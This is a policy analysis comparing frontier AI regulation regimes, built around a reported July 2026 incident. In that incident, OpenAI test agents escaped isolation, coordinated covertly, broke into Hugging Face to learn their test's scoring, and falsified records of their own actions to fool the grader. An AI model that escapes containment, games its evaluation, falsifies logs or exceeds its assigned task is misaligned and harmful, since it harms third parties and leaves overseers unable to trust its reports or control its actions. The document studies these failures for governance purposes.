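The federal government could argue in court that a state law conflicts with existing federal law or places too heavy a burden on trade between states. The conflict argument is difficult to make while Congress has no frontier safety law. PYMNTS describes pre-emption challenges to the RAISE Act as widely anticipated, but expects the act to take effect unless a court invalidates it.

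Congress has more power to stop states from enforcing their AI rules but has been reluctant to use it. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. A narrower law might pass more easily, especially if it set federal safety duties in exchange.

The effect of a federal override on state enforcement would depend on its wording. If Congress overrode only state laws written specifically for AI, state attorneys general could still use general consumer law to sue a developer that lied to customers about its safety tests. They would have to prove deception, and showing that the developer broke a promise would not be enough. Congress could instead set minimum duties and let the states enforce them.

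SB 53 already allows a limited version of this second approach, because California can accept an equivalent federal standard for incident reports. A developer that chose the federal standard and then failed to meet it would violate SB 53, so California's attorney general would enforce a rule that the federal government wrote.

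## How the five regimes handled the July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models and datasets. California's SB 53 was already in force. The EU's AI Office gained its enforcement powers about three weeks later, and New York's RAISE Act was almost six months from taking effect.

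### The attack and the investigation

On 8 July OpenAI began running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit flaws in software. It launched tens of thousands of agents running on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, which began on 11 July.

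Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test, so they looked for ways to cheat. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored, while Hugging Face thought they wanted the answers. No human had told them to attack anyone, and METR found that agents joined in even though they recognised the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

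According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets but no other customer-facing models, datasets or applications. There is no indication that anyone was physically hurt.

OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later. Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that, according to OpenAI's own technical report, the company had earlier failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

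Much of the public evidence comes from METR, whose three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 records of what agents did and how they reasoned. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the report. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. It also admits that it knew it risked discouraging other developers from inviting investigators in, but it stands by its findings.

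| Regime | Which rule applied? | Who found out, and how? | Who could act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitments | OpenAI's own framework, which said little about tests inside the company | OpenAI, from Hugging Face | OpenAI |
| UK testing | No rule specific to frontier models | The government had no right to a report | No authority with power over frontier developers |
| EU AI Act | Duties to reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents, if they cover the models involved | The AI Office, if OpenAI reported the attack | The Commission, from 2 August |
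| California, SB 53 | The duty to follow a framework, but in the state's view not the duty to report an incident | The state could read OpenAI's public disclosure and later issued a subpoena | The attorney general |
| New York, RAISE Act (if it had been in force) | The same duties as in California | DIGIT, if the attack met the definition of an incident | The attorney general |

### OpenAI's own commitments

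The voluntary period had ended in California by July 2026, but OpenAI had still made promises that went beyond the law. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework required safeguards before deployment for a model rated "high". It extended this requirement to development only for a model rated "critical". OpenAI could therefore argue that the framework did not require these safeguards for a "high" model still in testing.

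This is a serious weakness in a framework for models that can hack, because a model under test can attack a real company as a released one can. OpenAI concluded in its technical report that the guardrails it uses in its products would have flagged the incident as unsafe, so the company had relevant protection but had not applied it where the agents were running. Testers may need to turn off some safeguards, as UK AISI does, but they can still monitor the agents and keep them away from other people's computers.

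When OpenAI (2026) disclosed the attack on 21 July, it promised a review with outside advisers, overseen by its Safety and Security Committee. It later published its technical report and METR's investigation. Most of the voluntary commitments of 2023 and 2024 would have led outsiders to expect less openness. But OpenAI chose what to investigate and when to publish, and only its own management and board could order changes under the framework. According to Constantin, the company is rewriting its safety rules because of the attack.

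### Whether California's reporting duty applied

Pho reported that California officials said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The definition of a critical safety incident, reproduced in an analysis for the California State Assembly, supports their position on most points.

| What SB 53 counts as a critical safety incident | The Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their modification or theft, causing death or injury | Nobody was hurt |
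| Harm from a catastrophic risk that materializes | The agents carried out a cyberattack without human oversight, but the reported harm was far below 50 casualties or $1 billion |
| Loss of control causing death or injury | OpenAI lost control, but nobody was hurt |
| A model's deception of its developer, to get around controls or monitoring, that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

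The case for reporting therefore depends on deception. METR found that agents had researched how to alter or delete the records of their own actions. About 7 percent of the records it evaluated contained successful falsifications, all small. SB 53 exempts deception in a test designed to provoke it, but ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking skill, so the exemption probably would not apply.

The agents falsified their records to deceive the automated system that scored their work. They expected it to read the records to check how they had solved each task, but OpenAI had not set up that check. The state could argue that the agents had not got around any control, because the check they tried to fool did not exist. A critic could reply that OpenAI's staff might also need to rely on the records as evidence, so falsifying them undermined the company's monitoring.

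Even if the agents' conduct counted as deception of the developer, it would also have to show "materially increased catastrophic risk". The falsifications were small and the agents were trying to pass a test, which weighs against such a finding. But SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk covers models that carry out cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight or evade their developer's control, and hundreds of agents had just done both. The requirement also depends on how much the risk increased, so the limited damage to Hugging Face does not settle the matter.

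The state's reading is reasonable, but a court could accept the opposite one. If OpenAI had kept the attack secret because it believed the definition did not apply, the state might never have had the chance to disagree.

SB 53's duties to follow a published framework and to give the state summaries of internal-use assessments did not depend on this definition. Forlini reported a complaint by the Midas Project that OpenAI had not published the loss-of-control assessments it had promised. That complaint is therefore relevant to this attack too, although it concerns different documents.

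### Wiener's criticism and OpenAI's proposed amendment

Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Pho that Governor Newsom should have accepted the original, stricter bill, SB 1047, which defined reportable incidents more broadly. They included cases where a model autonomously did something no user had requested, if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Developers would have had 72 hours to report an incident to the attorney general.

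That definition fits the Hugging Face attack better because it did not require an injury. OpenAI could still have argued that the risk of critical harm had not demonstrably increased. A duty to report would have informed the state earlier and more reliably than a company's decision to publish, though it would not have stopped the attack, which was over before OpenAI knew about it.

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law. According to Constantin, it was the first major AI developer to do so. OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 the year before. The legislature's session ended ten days after the request, which left little time for an amendment in 2026.

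OpenAI wanted developers to monitor models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation. It defined these incidents as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development.

OpenAI's new definition would cover the attack on Hugging Face, because the agents got through another company's security and reached its customers' data. It would also cover some failed attacks, since the conduct only has to be capable of causing a breach. A group of nonprofits alleges in a separate lawsuit that an AI agent submitted a false report to the Philadelphia police. The definition would probably not cover this, because an agent could do it without bypassing any security. It also would not cover an attack on the developer's own computers, although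 the proposed cybersecurity requirements might help to prevent one.

Extending the law to models in training would not be enough to close the gap. SB 53 already applies to incidents involving models that a company uses only internally. In the state's view, the Hugging Face attack fell outside the reporting duty because it did not cause the kind of harm that the definition requires. The new definition is therefore the more important part of OpenAI's proposal, provided lawmakers also require companies to report whatever it covers. Otherwise, a company could monitor its models carefully and keep what it found to itself.

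Some observers suspect that OpenAI also wants to slow its competitors. One expert said the request could help the company keep its lead (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Darren Kimura, a technology executive, said that large companies such as OpenAI may be able to afford new safeguards when competitors cannot.

OpenAI said its stronger security had required "substantial engineering work" and delayed research. Because the company had already begun adopting these measures, a legal duty to adopt them would burden its rivals more than it would burden OpenAI.

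OpenAI says it made the request to "raise the safety and security bar across the industry". The cost to rivals can be consistent with that aim as well as with the suspicion about OpenAI's motives. If only one developer pays for secure testing, a less careful competitor can work faster and more cheaply, while companies such as Hugging Face bear the risk. A common rule would remove that advantage. Lawmakers could reduce the burden on smaller companies by applying the most expensive requirements only to developers above SB 53's revenue threshold, or by scaling them to a model's hacking ability.

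### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation in September, served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September and sued on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC as defendants.

The caption of the complaint cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, but not SB 53. SB 53 could still matter, because the Unfair Competition Law prohibits "unlawful" business practices and lets a plaintiff rely on breaches of other statutes. If the attorney general proved that OpenAI had ignored its SB 53 framework, he could present that as an unlawful practice.

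The Unfair Competition Law also prohibits unfair and fraudulent practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested models in secure environments with robust monitoring, while it knew of evidence that its safeguards were inadequate. He also alleges that it failed to follow its own policies. To win on deception, he would have to show that the public was likely to be misled, but not that the attack met SB 53's definition of an incident.

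Public nuisance law concerns interference with rights that a community shares. California courts have applied it to companies that promoted lead paint, but applying it to AI testing is much less familiar. OpenAI could argue that an attack on one company did not affect the public at large. Bonta argues that the agents' behaviour threatens anyone who depends on an internet-connected computer, and that the attack was not an isolated case.

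Bonta's main evidence of a pattern in the complaint is OpenAI's alleged admission to investigators that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Xinhua's account of the complaint, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. If both figures are correct and count the same kind of event, the public knew about roughly a third of them. The total does not show how serious each incident was, and some may have caused no harm outside the company.

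Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. He says the company answered his subpoenas mainly with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports the allegation that OpenAI withheld details of "the full universe of incidents". METR, by contrast, says OpenAI gave it more than a thousand unredacted records. If Bonta's account is right, METR, a private evaluator invited by OpenAI, learned more about the attack than the state did through its subpoenas.

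OpenAI rejects this account. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said OpenAI had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with the attorney general. The company also told CNBC that it had notified affected organisations (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

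The state wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and remove the danger to the public. It also wants the company to repay money it obtained improperly, give up profits from the alleged violations, and pay civil penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant.

The penalties would depend on what the court counted as a violation. If it counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, the two defendants would owe $400,000 in total, less than SB 53's maximum for a single violation. If it counted misleading statements separately, the total could be far larger. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson under this law and a similar one, based on many individual marketing communications about pelvic mesh.

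The orders may matter more than the money, because SB 53's penalty section doesn't provide for orders. Bonta probably chose other laws partly for that reason and partly because it was unclear whether the attack was reportable. The disadvantage is that a judge would have to decide what safe testing requires without a detailed standard in the statute.

Private organisations have used the Unfair Competition Law too. In November four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business, in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). They could not sue under SB 53, but the Unfair Competition Law lets them seek a court order if they show that the companies' conduct cost them money or property. Their suit against five developers gives some support to OpenAI's point that it is not the only developer with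 the problem.

### New York's final text applied to the attack

The RAISE Act would probably not have given New York an earlier warning. Its final text uses California's definition of a critical safety incident, so whether OpenAI had to report would have depended on the same argument over deception. The broader definition in the original text would probably have covered the attack.

If the attack qualified, and OpenAI had found the falsified records on 31 July, it would have had to tell New York by 3 August and California by 15 August. Both deadlines would have passed before METR published its findings on 26 August.

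The Act would also have required a link between each model and New York. Offering GPT-5.6 Sol to customers there would have been enough for that model. The unreleased model would have needed another link, such as staff working on it in New York. Hugging Face has its headquarters in New York City, but the Act's test is where somebody develops, deploys or operates the model. The attorney general might have argued that agents inside a New York company's systems were operating in the state, but a court might not have agreed.

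DIGIT could try to use its rule-making power to require reports of attacks that hurt nobody, though a developer might argue in court that such a rule expanded the statutory definition.

### What the EU and the UK did

OpenAI has signed the EU's code of practice, which treats a cyberattack by a model as a serious incident if it causes a serious cybersecurity breach, even without a death, an injury or $1 billion in damage. The company knew about the attack by 21 July, so its first report to the AI Office would have been due by 26 July.

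But lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers this attack. The agents ran inside OpenAI, and at least one of the models they used was not on the market. The Commission's guidelines treat some internal uses as placing a model on the market, but it is not obvious that a test counts. The Act may apply more easily to GPT-5.6 Sol if OpenAI was already selling it in the EU.

OpenAI could also argue that the Commission cannot fine it for conduct before 2 August, when the Commission's power to impose fines began. The Commission would have a stronger case if a breach continued after that date, for example if OpenAI still had not reduced the risk or reported the incident properly.

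By early December the AI Office's investigation of OpenAI had not become a formal case. California had already filed its lawsuit, although the Commission has broader powers over frontier models than the state's attorney general has under SB 53.

OpenAI had no duty to report the attack to the British government, and the agents were running in OpenAI's own experiment, not in a UK AISI test. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, OpenAI later said that other incidents involving UK AISI and the security company Irregular were separate from the attack. Britain's Computer Misuse Act makes unauthorised access a crime, but a prosecutor must prove that a person intended it.

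Ministers defended voluntary testing in August and discussed near-miss reporting in October. Near-miss reporting would have been more relevant to this attack than compulsory testing before release, because the agents attacked Hugging Face during development, when a government test might not yet have begun.

### Gaps between rule-writing, monitoring and enforcement

Hugging Face detected the attack because it was the victim; none of the five regimes detected it. Reporting deadlines start only once a developer knows of or suspects an incident, so a developer that monitors its agents poorly gets more time to report, unless a separate rule requires it to look for incidents. The monitoring duty that OpenAI has requested would address this problem.

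The people who wrote California's SB 53 also limited what the state would learn. The Carnegie report by Ziosi and colleagues says the law is meant to produce evidence about AI risks, so that policymakers do not have to choose between acting too early and acting too late. Yet the law's reporting system did not supply the figure of more than 80 losses of control. That figure came from an investigation by the attorney general, who enforces the law, after OpenAI had made the attack public.

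Even with better reporting, the state would depend on the company to explain what went wrong. METR has called for independent investigations of serious cases (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*). Investigators would examine which safeguards were active, whether agents deceived people or worked together, whether training had encouraged the behaviour, and whether the developer's planned remedies would work. A full investigation could take weeks or months, though METR suggests a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner.

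In American aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes and recommends changes but cannot fine an airline, so companies have less reason to treat its investigators as opponents. None of the five regimes has an equivalent for AI. METR came closest in this case, but it had access only because OpenAI invited it.

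## Where each regime lies between self-regulation and regulation

Most of the five regimes have no single place between self-regulation and government regulation, because a government can control one job and have no part in another. British officials test models but cannot punish a developer over the results. California can punish developers for breaking their own safety frameworks, although SB 53 gives state officials no right to test models. The table lists who does each job and whether a developer may lawfully decline. New York's row describes the RAISE Act as it will apply from January 2027.

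| Regime | Rule-writing | Monitoring | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary period | The company decides whether to have a framework and what it contains. It may decline. | The company tests its own models and chooses what to publish. It may decline. | Customers, investors and the press apply pressure. No authority can make the company keep its framework. |
| UK testing | Same as the voluntary period. | UK AISI tests the models a company shares, and the company runs its own tests. It may decline. | Same as the voluntary period. |
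| California, SB 53 | The state requires a framework on ten subjects, and the company decides what to promise. It may not decline. | The company monitors itself and reports to the public and the Office of Emergency Services. It must report but may refuse outside testers. | The attorney general sues and a court sets the penalty. The company may not decline. |
| New York, RAISE Act | Same as California, but DIGIT may add rules. | Same as California, with reports to DIGIT. | The attorney general sues, and DIGIT penalizes failures over disclosure statements. The company may not decline. |
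| EU AI Act and code | The legislature sets broad duties, independent experts wrote the code, and the company writes its framework. It may decline the code but not the duties. | The company reports to the AI Office, which can demand documents and test the model. It may not decline. | The Commission investigates and fines, and the company can go to court. It may not decline. |

### The voluntary period and UK testing

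The voluntary period best fits Black's category of voluntary self-regulation, in which government plays no part. The fit is imperfect because governments asked for the promises of 2023 and 2024, though they let the companies decide what to promise. If companies signed mainly to avoid legislation, "coerced" self-regulation would be a better name, but their motives are hard to establish.

Companies were free to fall short of their promises, and several did. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine frontier AI laws, bills and voluntary schemes, reports that the Midas Project gave Anthropic a B– on the Seoul commitments and the other leading developers a C or worse.

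The UK's arrangement is closest to "verified" self-regulation, in which a third party checks compliance. Here the state is the third party, and it mostly measures what a model can do, not whether the company has kept its promises. The company still decides what to do with the results. According to the Civitas Institute, UK AISI found that an unskilled attacker could use Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to carry out extensive cyberattacks, and both companies withheld general access to them. But the companies' own tests had given similar results, so they might have withheld access without UK AISI's findings.

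### Is SB 53 enforced self-regulation?

SB 53 resembles Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation because each company writes its own rules and the state can punish it for breaking them. The law lacks most of the other elements of his model.

| Braithwaite's model | SB 53 |
|---|---|
| The state compels each company to write its own rules | Yes, for large developers |
| The legislature sets minimum standards | No, only a list of subjects |
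| A public agency approves the rules | No |
| An independent group inside the company monitors compliance, and the agency audits it | No, the company chooses its own internal governance |
| The head of that group must tell the agency if managers overrule it | No, though the law protects some employees who choose to report |
| The state punishes breaches of the company's own rules | Yes |

The law is "enforced" in both of Ayres and Braithwaite's senses, but because no agency has to approve a company's framework, the company can reduce its legal risk by promising less. Suppose one developer promises to have outsiders test whether each of its models can help with biological weapons, while another promises only to consider such tests. If neither arranges a test for its next model, the first faces a penalty of up to $1 million and the second faces none. An agency with the power to approve frameworks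 could have rejected the second developer's.

SB 53 is therefore better described as meta-regulation, in which the state requires companies to manage their own risks without prescribing how. It is stricter than the usual form because it penalizes a company for breaking its own plan, but weaker because it does not assign any official to judge how well the company manages its risks.

One argument against requiring approval is that an agency without enough experts might approve a weak framework, and the company could then cite that approval in its defence. The American Enterprise Institute also argues that lawmakers should start with compulsory disclosure, because detailed rules would soon fall behind the technology. That is a good reason for the state not to write detailed rules, but a weaker one for doing without approval, because companies would still write their own rules and could propose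 changes as the technology developed.

New York's RAISE Act fits the same type. DIGIT's rule-making power could bring the act closer to enforced self-regulation, but letting an agency reject a framework would probably require a new law.

### "Trust but verify" or only disclosure?

The Carnegie report by Ziosi and colleagues describes SB 53 as a "trust but verify" law, in which companies manage their own risks and public bodies check their claims. The phrase comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Newsom commissioned after he vetoed SB 1047. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar co-led the California report and helped write Carnegie's, so Carnegie's reading comes partly from someone who shaped the policy.

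Others think the law requires little besides disclosure. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that California has no systematic way to check compliance and must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. It quotes the California report's warning that "transparency alone is insufficient" without independent verification, and Newsom's statement that the bill "does a little, not enough".

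The legislature's descriptions give this view some support. An analysis for the California Legislature called the bill "very light-touch", and in the findings of *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), the California Legislature says it intends "to create more transparency". The law firm DLA Piper (2026) also concludes that the state laws focus on transparency and reporting and place few substantive limits on developers.

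SB 53 does more than mandate disclosure. If a company skipped a test it had promised, its admission would be evidence of a violation, whereas a pure disclosure law would let the company skip the test as long as it admitted doing so.

SB 53 aims to "verify" companies' safety claims, but it provides for no audit or inspection that would show whether their documents are true. The state can only compare one company document with another. When OpenAI's system cards appeared to lack the risk tiers it had promised, a watchdog group publicly raised the problem. Americans for Responsible Innovation had expected enforcement to begin in roughly this way. Carnegie's report accepts that California needs a stronger system for evaluating models, so the two sides disagree less about what is missing than about whether SB 53 is a sound base to build on.

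### Is the EU code co-regulation?

CSIS calls the EU's arrangement "coregulatory", and the rule-writing mostly fits this description. The AI Act sets broad goals, and experts outside government wrote a code setting out how companies could meet them. But the Commission chose those experts and judged the result, so the state had more control than it would over a code drafted by an industry association.

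The label is also hard to reconcile with the EU institutions' 2003 agreement not to use co-regulation where fundamental rights were at stake, because the systemic risks the AI Act covers include threats to those rights.

The Act's duties are general, which does not fit the alternative view that the EU has detailed regulation with an optional route to compliance. That view could become accurate in practice if the Commission accepted only compliance measures that closely match the code.

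Outside testing could show whether the code is voluntary in practice. According to CSIS, the code requires independent evaluators unless the model is similar to one already considered safe or the company cannot find qualified people. The Act requires evaluation but lets the company do it internally. Suppose Meta, which has not signed the code, tested a model thoroughly with its own staff. The code would be voluntary if the Commission accepted this, but if it insisted on outside evaluators, Meta would have to follow this part of the code without having signed it.

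The Commission appears not to have decided such a case yet. For now, co-regulation best describes how the EU writes its rules, but monitoring and enforcement are closer to ordinary government regulation, because officials can demand evidence, test a model and impose a fine without the company's agreement.

### Two counts out of three

Two counts devised for this reference make the regimes easier to compare, though neither is an established measure. The first is the number of jobs the state does, with a shared job counted as half. The second is the number of jobs a company cannot lawfully decline.

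The state counts as a monitor only if its staff can gather information themselves under the regime, rather than just receive companies' reports. The counts leave out general laws, such as consumer law, that apply to every business.

| Regime | State's part in rule-writing | In monitoring | In enforcement | Jobs done by the state | Jobs the company cannot decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary period | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
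| UK testing | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| California | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 3 |
| New York (from 2027) | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 3 |
| EU | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The UK gets half a point for monitoring because companies also test their own models and choose which ones to share. New York scores no higher than California because, even if DIGIT adopts rules about frameworks, companies will still write the frameworks, so rule-writing will remain shared. The EU would score 2.5 if the experts who wrote the code counted as part of the state, but half a point for rule-writing is fairer because signatories would still set their own thresholds.

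Adding up the points assumes that the three jobs matter equally, which is debatable. Some of the results hold whatever weight each job gets:

- The EU never ranks below another regime, because no regime scores higher than it on any job.
- The voluntary period never ranks above another regime.
- California and New York always tie.
- California, New York and the EU always rank above the UK and the voluntary period on the number of jobs a company cannot decline.

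Whether the UK or California ranks higher on the state's part depends on the weights. California leads by 1.5 to 0.5 when the jobs count equally. The two tie at 0.3 if monitoring carries 60 percent of the weight and the other two jobs carry 20 percent each (0.5 × 0.6 for the UK, and 0.5 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.2 for California). With any more weight on monitoring, the UK moves ahead. Someone who thinks good information matters far more than penalties could reasonably prefer that ranking.

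The EU's lead over California and New York is also fragile because it comes entirely from monitoring. It disappears if monitoring gets no weight, or if a report that officials must review counts as shared monitoring, which raises both states to 2.

### A sixth case: Illinois

The counts were not designed for Illinois's frontier AI law, so applying them to it tests how well they work on other regimes. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on 6 July 2026, according to *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026). The American Enterprise Institute groups it with the California and New York laws, and *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (Dunne, 2026) suggests that the three states coordinated deliberately. The Daily Herald reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill.

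Much of the text in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* matches California's law. A large developer must publish and follow a framework covering the same ten subjects, and no agency approves it. The developer must also register with the state every year and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The maximum penalties are the same as New York's, and only the attorney general can sue for them. Registration begins in January 2027, but the framework and audit duties begin a year later, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains.

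The main difference is that a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it has complied with the law's requirements on frameworks and transparency. The developer pays the auditor, but the payment cannot depend on the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted documents. The developer must then publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report, and it faces a penalty if it skips the audit.

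Illinois scores 1.5 and 3, the same as California. State law requires the company to write the framework, and the state enforces it, but state staff still gather no information themselves. The auditor does not raise the score because the first count gives credit only for the state's role. This is a flaw in the count, since a company that must open its records to an outsider is under closer scrutiny than one that only reports on itself. If independent outsiders earned the same credit as the state, Illinois's first score would rise to 2.

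That would put Illinois level with the EU, though their checks differ. Illinois's audit happens every year without an official ordering it, while the AI Office may never use its power to test a given model. But the audit checks only compliance, not whether the framework is good enough. The state is also entitled only to the redacted report, so the auditor may learn things the attorney general never sees.

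### Licensed private regulators

Dean Ball, a policy researcher who now works at OpenAI, has proposed giving private bodies much more of the work. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) describes a government commission that would license several private regulators. Each regulator would publish its own safety standards, certify the developers that chose to join and audit them once a year.

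A certified developer would be protected from tort liability, the duty to compensate people for wrongful harm, when customers caused harm by misusing its model. The protection would not apply if the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if the harm came from the developer's own use of a model. OpenAI was running those agents itself, so it could not have relied on this protection against a claim from Hugging Face.

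Private regulators that compete for clients have a reason to be lenient. To counter this, Ball would let the commission revoke the licence of a negligent regulator, which would end the protection of every developer it had certified. A careful company would avoid a lax regulator, because another client's accident could end its own protection. But revocation punishes careful and careless clients alike, so the commission might hesitate to use it. Ball calls it a blunt instrument and wants it used only for serious misconduct.

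The proposal scores 1 and 0 on the two counts. The state would not help write the standards, but it would share enforcement, and it would share monitoring because the commission could investigate certified developers. A developer could stay out of the scheme entirely and remain subject to ordinary tort law.

This puts the proposal close to the UK's 0.5 and 0, although the two have little in common. The UK uses public testers, and their findings have no legal consequences. Ball would use private testers, and losing certification could expose a company to expensive lawsuits.

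Membership could also be compulsory. Ball draws on *Regulatory Markets*, a paper by Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. In their model, companies must choose a licensed regulator but can switch to another. Compulsory membership alone would raise Ball's second count from 0 to 3 without changing who does any of the work.

Hadfield and Clark also see a difficulty with private rule-writing. They say that many choices in AI regulation are about values, such as how much risk to accept in return for efficiency, and that modern societies make such choices through institutions accountable to citizens. Ball would not give the commission broad power to make rules, so private regulators would make many of these choices.

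*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, August 2026) also proposes using private verifiers but gives the government more control. Companies would have to meet federal standards, and officials would do most of the checking. The government would accredit the verifiers and eventually assign one to each area of risk. Developers could still choose verifiers for some work, but could not avoid scrutiny by hiring only lenient ones.

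### Objections to the spectrum

A single line between self-regulation and government regulation hides how each regime divides the work of writing, monitoring and enforcing rules. The UK and Ball's proposal show that very different arrangements can end up side by side. The scores also leave out how many models a regime covers. CSIS reports that in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI was tracking three models above California's computing threshold and about fifteen more that passed only the EU's. The line is useful for rankings that hold under any weighting, but the full table is a better guide for finer comparisons.

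Authorities had not used all their legal powers by early December 2026. If the first count credited only the powers they had used, the EU would fall to 1 because it had requested information from companies but opened no formal case. California would fall to 0.5 because it had sued OpenAI under other laws but had announced no penalty under SB 53. The UK, whose institute had tested dozens of models, would also score 0.5. New York would score 0 because its Act was not yet in force.

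An unused power can still change how a company behaves, for example by making it readier to answer informal questions. The powers are also new, so a few months without a case prove little. But an unused power is less likely to have this effect when companies are unsure what the law requires. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* says that OpenAI did not report an incident in May 2026 involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. The institute thinks that uncertainty about the scope of the EU's reporting duty may be partly to blame.

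Governments can also intervene without a frontier safety law, so a count of those laws alone would miss some interventions. The United States has no federal frontier safety statute, yet its export controls led Anthropic to disable two models for everyone in June 2026. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, wants any such restriction to come with mandatory disclosure and access to the courts.

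The most serious objection is that more state involvement does not necessarily mean more safety. A government can write bad rules or employ inspectors who miss the danger, and a careful company may do more than any law requires. SB 53 and the EU both score 3 for jobs a company cannot decline, but the EU requires a developer to reduce a catastrophic risk it has found. SB 53 does not, as Americans for Responsible Innovation points out. Under SB 53, the developer must reduce the risk only if its own framework promises it.

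The counts cannot resolve this objection because they measure how far a company's conduct depends on its own choice, not how safe that conduct is. Under the voluntary regime, a developer with excellent safeguards would get the same score as one with poor safeguards, and either could drop its safeguards without breaking a frontier safety law.
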